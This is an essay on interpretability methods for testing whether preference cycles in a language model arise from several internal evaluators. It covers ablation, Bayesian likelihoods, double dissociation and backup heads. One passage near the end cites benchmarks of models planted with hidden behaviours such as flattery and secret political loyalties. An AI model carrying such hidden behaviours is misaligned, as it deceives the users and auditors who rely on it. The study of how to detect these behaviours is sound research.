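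The fourth step follows Pinto, who also requires doses on both sides of the point where half the effect appears. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of dose ranges met that standard. To find this point for a suspected evaluator, researchers can use separate questions in which only that evaluator's criterion varies. If the model reaches the safety limit before its answers to those questions change much, the intervention is not selective enough to test the hypothesis, whatever happens to the cycles at higher doses.

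## Which results would favour several evaluators?

If a model's cycles come from several evaluators, removing one evaluator should leave a particular ranking that researchers can predict before they intervene. Most rival explanations predict a different ranking, or none in particular. Correctly predicting the remaining ranking is therefore much better evidence of several evaluators than the loss of cycles alone.

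### Predicting the ranking in advance

Suppose a model compares five plans for spending flood relief money, and researchers suspect that three evaluators vote on each pair:

| Suspected evaluator | Weight | Its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.40 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Safety | 0.35 | C, D, E, A, B |
| People helped | 0.25 | E, A, B, C, D |

The combined choices contain four cyclic triads out of ten, and plan E is in all four.

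The researchers should estimate the three rankings before modifying the model, using questions outside the cycle experiment, such as which of two plans is fairer. They can estimate the weights from the model's choices between other plans. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional agents, each with random weights on five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. The weights they estimated from the models' choices between new options correlated with the agents' weights at 0.84 and 0.87, which shows that choices can reveal weights quite accurately. But a single weighted sum would produce the same choices, so this doesn't mean that each attribute had its own evaluator.

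Under a weighted vote, the rankings and weights imply a result for each intervention:

| Intervention | Predicted ranking | Original choices that must reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate fairness | C, D, E, A, B | 4 of 10 |
| Ablate safety | A, B, C, D, E | 2 of 10 |
| Ablate people helped | A, B, C, D, E | 2 of 10 |
| Amplify people helped until it outweighs the rest | E, A, B, C, D | 2 of 10 |

Five options can be ranked in 120 ways. A process that produced one of these rankings at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching a given prediction exactly. It would have a 5 in 120 chance of either matching the prediction or differing from it only by a swap of two neighbouring options.

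But real disturbances don't produce rankings at random, because they usually leave most of the original choices in place. In this example, only the fairness ranking and the people-helped ranking are within two reversals of the original choices, so any disturbance that removes all the cycles by reversing two choices must produce one of them. The researchers therefore learn little if they ablate safety and find the fairness ranking. Ablating fairness is a better experiment, because the prediction requires four particular choices to reverse and the other six to stay the same. There are 210 ways to pick four choices out of ten, and only one of them gives the predicted ranking.

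A default rule can also produce the predicted ranking. If the safest plans have the longest descriptions, a model that falls back on length after losing fairness will rank the plans C, D, E, A, B. The researchers should write the descriptions so that length, familiarity and other simple cues produce rankings very different from every predicted one.

### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's mind. Let $p$ be the initial probability that the model has several evaluators, $L_1$ the probability of the result if it does, and $L_2$ the probability of the result if one of the rival explanations is true. The new probability is

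$$\frac{p\,L_1}{p\,L_1 + (1-p)\,L_2}$$

The likelihoods below are invented for illustration, and the last column starts from even odds:

| Result | If several evaluators | If a rival is true | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles disappear, whatever the ranking | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Cycles disappear and the predicted ranking remains | 0.50 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Cycles disappear but another ranking remains | 0.30 | 0.58 | 34% |
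| Some cycles remain | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |

Restored transitivity alone hardly changes the odds that the model had several evaluators. The odds rise a lot if the intervention also produces the ranking that the several-evaluators hypothesis predicted. An unexpected ranking counts against the hypothesis, even though the cycles are gone.

These conclusions depend heavily on the figure of 0.02. If a length rule or a mild disturbance would produce the predicted ranking 30% of the time, the match raises the probability of several evaluators only to about 63%. The starting probability also matters. With the original figures, someone who initially gave several evaluators a 10% chance would raise that to 74% after the match.

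### Double dissociation

One successful ablation might work only because its target was easy to disrupt. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have the same problem. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts an example from Hans-Lukas Teuber, in which damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This could mean that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, or just that the visual task is more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber wanted a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern, which would complete a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) gives a standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

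For the flood relief model, one ablation should remove the influence of fairness but not safety, and another should do the reverse. If fairness comparisons were harder than safety comparisons, general damage could explain the first result but not the second.

Language models can show this pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on six models and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most and replaced their activations with values from a version of the question with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language (20.4% against less than 0.5%) and weaker for social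 reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%). These domains are much less alike than fairness and safety, which may share most of an axis if Che and Wu's results generalise.

Evidence on more closely related behaviours is mixed. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). Steering along the direction for one behaviour changed that behaviour strongly and the other two very little. But *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to represent sycophancy represented agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, steering along it also cut agreement with correct statements of hard facts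 by 30%. A separation found with one method should therefore be tested again on the model and questions used in the cycle experiment.

### Can one system produce a double dissociation?

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse allergy. People digest both foods with the same system, and only a few late chemical steps differ, but we might conclude from these two cases that the systems are separate.

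Another of Chater's examples involves backup strategies. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left hand. Someone with injured legs can write while sitting down but can't pick fruit. Writing and fruit-picking dissociate in both directions, even though a healthy person uses the right hand and the legs for both.

Working models support the objection. Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, used a model with no separate verbal and spatial systems to reproduce a double dissociation from an existing experiment. In that experiment, a spatial distraction mainly disrupted spatial memory and a verbal distraction disrupted verbal memory. In their model, a distraction does more harm when it shares more features with the material people are trying to remember. *Double Dissociation and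 Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules even when it has them. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, describes psychological functions as the work of distributed, changing networks rather than separate modules.

Davies replies that double dissociation was never meant as proof, because evidence doesn't logically entail an explanatory theory in any science. Researchers instead have to judge which theory best explains all the evidence. Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, still count dissociations as support for a modular mind. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be informative if whole classes of models can't reproduce it.

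This seems right for language models too. A double dissociation between fairness and safety would make general damage or a single default rule an unlikely explanation, but it would not exclude a single evaluator with two inputs. The ranking left by each ablation can rule out more alternatives. If there are two evaluators, removing either one should leave a complete ranking. The threshold rule fails this test because removing its cheapness signal leaves ties. An additive-difference rule would pass, so passing would not prove that the model had two evaluators.

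Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. A single process can't produce this pattern if performance on both tasks always improves as that process improves. They argue that the pattern is enough to infer at least two processes. But these aren't necessarily two evaluators, since the threshold rule's two inputs would also count as two processes.

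### Putting the signal back

If removing a signal removed the cycles, restoring it should bring the same cycles back. The simplest test, putting back exactly what the ablation removed in the same place, is nearly useless because it recreates the unmodified model, so the cycles will return whatever caused them.

A better test restores only the part that matters under the hypothesis. Suppose researchers ablate several whole components and the cycles disappear. They then restore only the fairness direction's share of the lost output. If fairness was the missing evaluator, the original cycles should return, but not when the researchers instead restore an equally large share along unrelated directions.

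The comparison should cover individual cycles as well as totals. Suppose 57 of 1,140 triads were cyclic before the ablation and 57 are cyclic after the restoration. If the second set were random, about three triads would appear in both. If 50 of the original 57 cycles returned, running in the same directions, that would be much stronger evidence than a return to the same total.

Researchers can also swap signals between options, for example by giving plan A the fairness signal that the model computed for plan E, and giving E the signal for A. The fairness ranking then becomes E, B, C, D, A. With the weights above, E should beat every other plan, which removes all four original cycles. Two new cycles should appear, one among A, B and C and the other among A, B and D. General damage is very unlikely to produce exactly this result, but a single evaluator that uses fairness as an input might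 still produce it.

Some cycles may fail to return even if the hypothesis is true. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the circuits researchers identify typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The team should decide beforehand how many cycles have to return.

It should also keep as much of the normal model running as possible. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied a common way of scoring a proposed circuit: replacing the signals outside it and measuring how well the model's output is preserved. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases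 of this kind, the ranking reversed in 96. The replaced signals had evidently contributed to these mistakes, although 96% isn't an estimate for all cases.

### New options

A hypothesis that researchers built around five flood relief plans should also work for other plans. To test this, they should fix the direction, the dose and the method for combining the evaluators, then use separate questions to estimate how each evaluator would rank the new plans. These choices and rankings predict which triads of new plans will be cyclic before the intervention and which ranking will remain afterwards.

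Several correct predictions are stronger evidence than one, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the matches are independent. With the illustrative likelihoods, one match favours several evaluators by 25 to 1, and two independent matches would favour them by 625 to 1. But if the safest plans have the longest descriptions in both sets, a rule based on length would produce both matches, so the second adds very little evidence. New sets are most useful when they break the link between the suspected evaluators and simple cues in different ways.

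### Testing the procedure on models with a known answer

The error rates of these tests in cycle experiments are unknown. Researchers could measure them by building some models with several evaluators and others with one, then running the whole procedure on both kinds.

The best existing template is *InterpBench* (2024), for which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built 86 small models with known internal circuits. For each model, they specified a computation and assigned its steps to particular components. During training, they replaced a component's value with its value on another input. If the component had an assigned step, the model had to respond as the specified computation would. If it had none, the output was supposed to stay the same. Without this second requirement, components outside the intended circuit often influenced the answer.

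Researchers could train one group of models in which three components each rank the options by their own criterion and a later component counts the votes. In a second group, one component would apply a threshold rule that produces the same preference cycles on the same options. People who don't know which model is which would then run the full procedure, from finding the suspected evaluators to the final verdict. Their false positive rate is the share of threshold models they judge to have several evaluators, and their miss rate is the share of voting models they fail to recognise.

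Training on choices alone isn't enough, because a model could learn to imitate a three-way vote with a single comparison. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained two groups of models to make choices for fictional characters. Both groups chose well, but the parts of the added training that most affected the choices were around layer 38 in one group and layer 49 in the other. The characters' preferences were weighted sums, which can't produce cycles, so a cycle benchmark would need new training data.

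Planting can also fail in simpler ways. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models before using them. Only seven showed the planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant cases and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

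The error rate will also depend on how each mechanism is planted. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator different tools for finding hidden behaviours that had been planted in models. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool worked in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A cycle benchmark should therefore plant each mechanism in several ways. Even then, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

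A useful calibration would also need many models. If the procedure makes no false positives on 20 single-evaluator models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). With none on 60 models, the limit is about 5%, and reaching the 2% in the illustrative calculation takes about 150 models. Training that many is feasible if they are as small as those in *InterpBench*, most of which took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics card.

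Studies should report both false positives and missed evaluators. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reported both kinds of error for three circuit-finding methods on models from *InterpBench*, and 72% to 81% of the methods' errors were missed connections rather than false ones. A method with few false positives may therefore still miss many real evaluators.

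### When the cycles don't disappear

Cycles can survive the removal of a real evaluator because the others still disagree. Suppose a model has four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.27 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.23 | C, A, B |
| 4 | 0.20 | C, A, B |

Removing either evaluator 3 or evaluator 4 alone leaves the cycle in place, but removing both gives the transitive ranking A, B, C. A team that ablated evaluators one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither had contributed to the cycle.

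The rest of the model may also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, though it was usually incomplete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, in which the model has to complete a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help it to write "Mary". The model's original preference for the right name is 2.57 in log-odds, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Judging the three heads by that change alone would badly underestimate their contribution.

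To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much each head matters before and after they remove the main heads:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect of removing the head afterwards} - \text{effect of removing it before}$$

A backup head matters much more once the main heads are removed, whereas an irrelevant head has little effect before or after. This comparison ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. When Gong and colleagues held the heads it had picked at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate, removing the main heads did much more damage.

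Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a counterweight that was active all along. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models, where one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. They then varied this main signal from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through removal ($\lambda = 0$), to its value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

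$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ opposes the main signal. Removing the main signal also removes this opposition, which reduces the effect of the ablation. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights in the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, so the two papers partly disagree about how that circuit works. Graded doses can help settle this, because a dormant backup should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should change steadily from the start.

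Either process could keep a cycle going after researchers ablate a real evaluator. Before interpreting a null result, they should therefore check whether the model still picks the fairer of two plans that differ only in fairness. If it does, the surviving cycles are almost no evidence about whether fairness caused them.

If accuracy on fairness comparisons falls to chance and the cycles remain, the result counts against the original hypothesis, at least for triads where it predicted that the cycles would vanish. The researchers should then look for backup components, hold them at their original outputs and repeat the ablation. They can also ablate suspected evaluators in pairs. Four suspected evaluators make only six pairs, but each joint ablation removes more of the model, so it needs its own controls for general damage.
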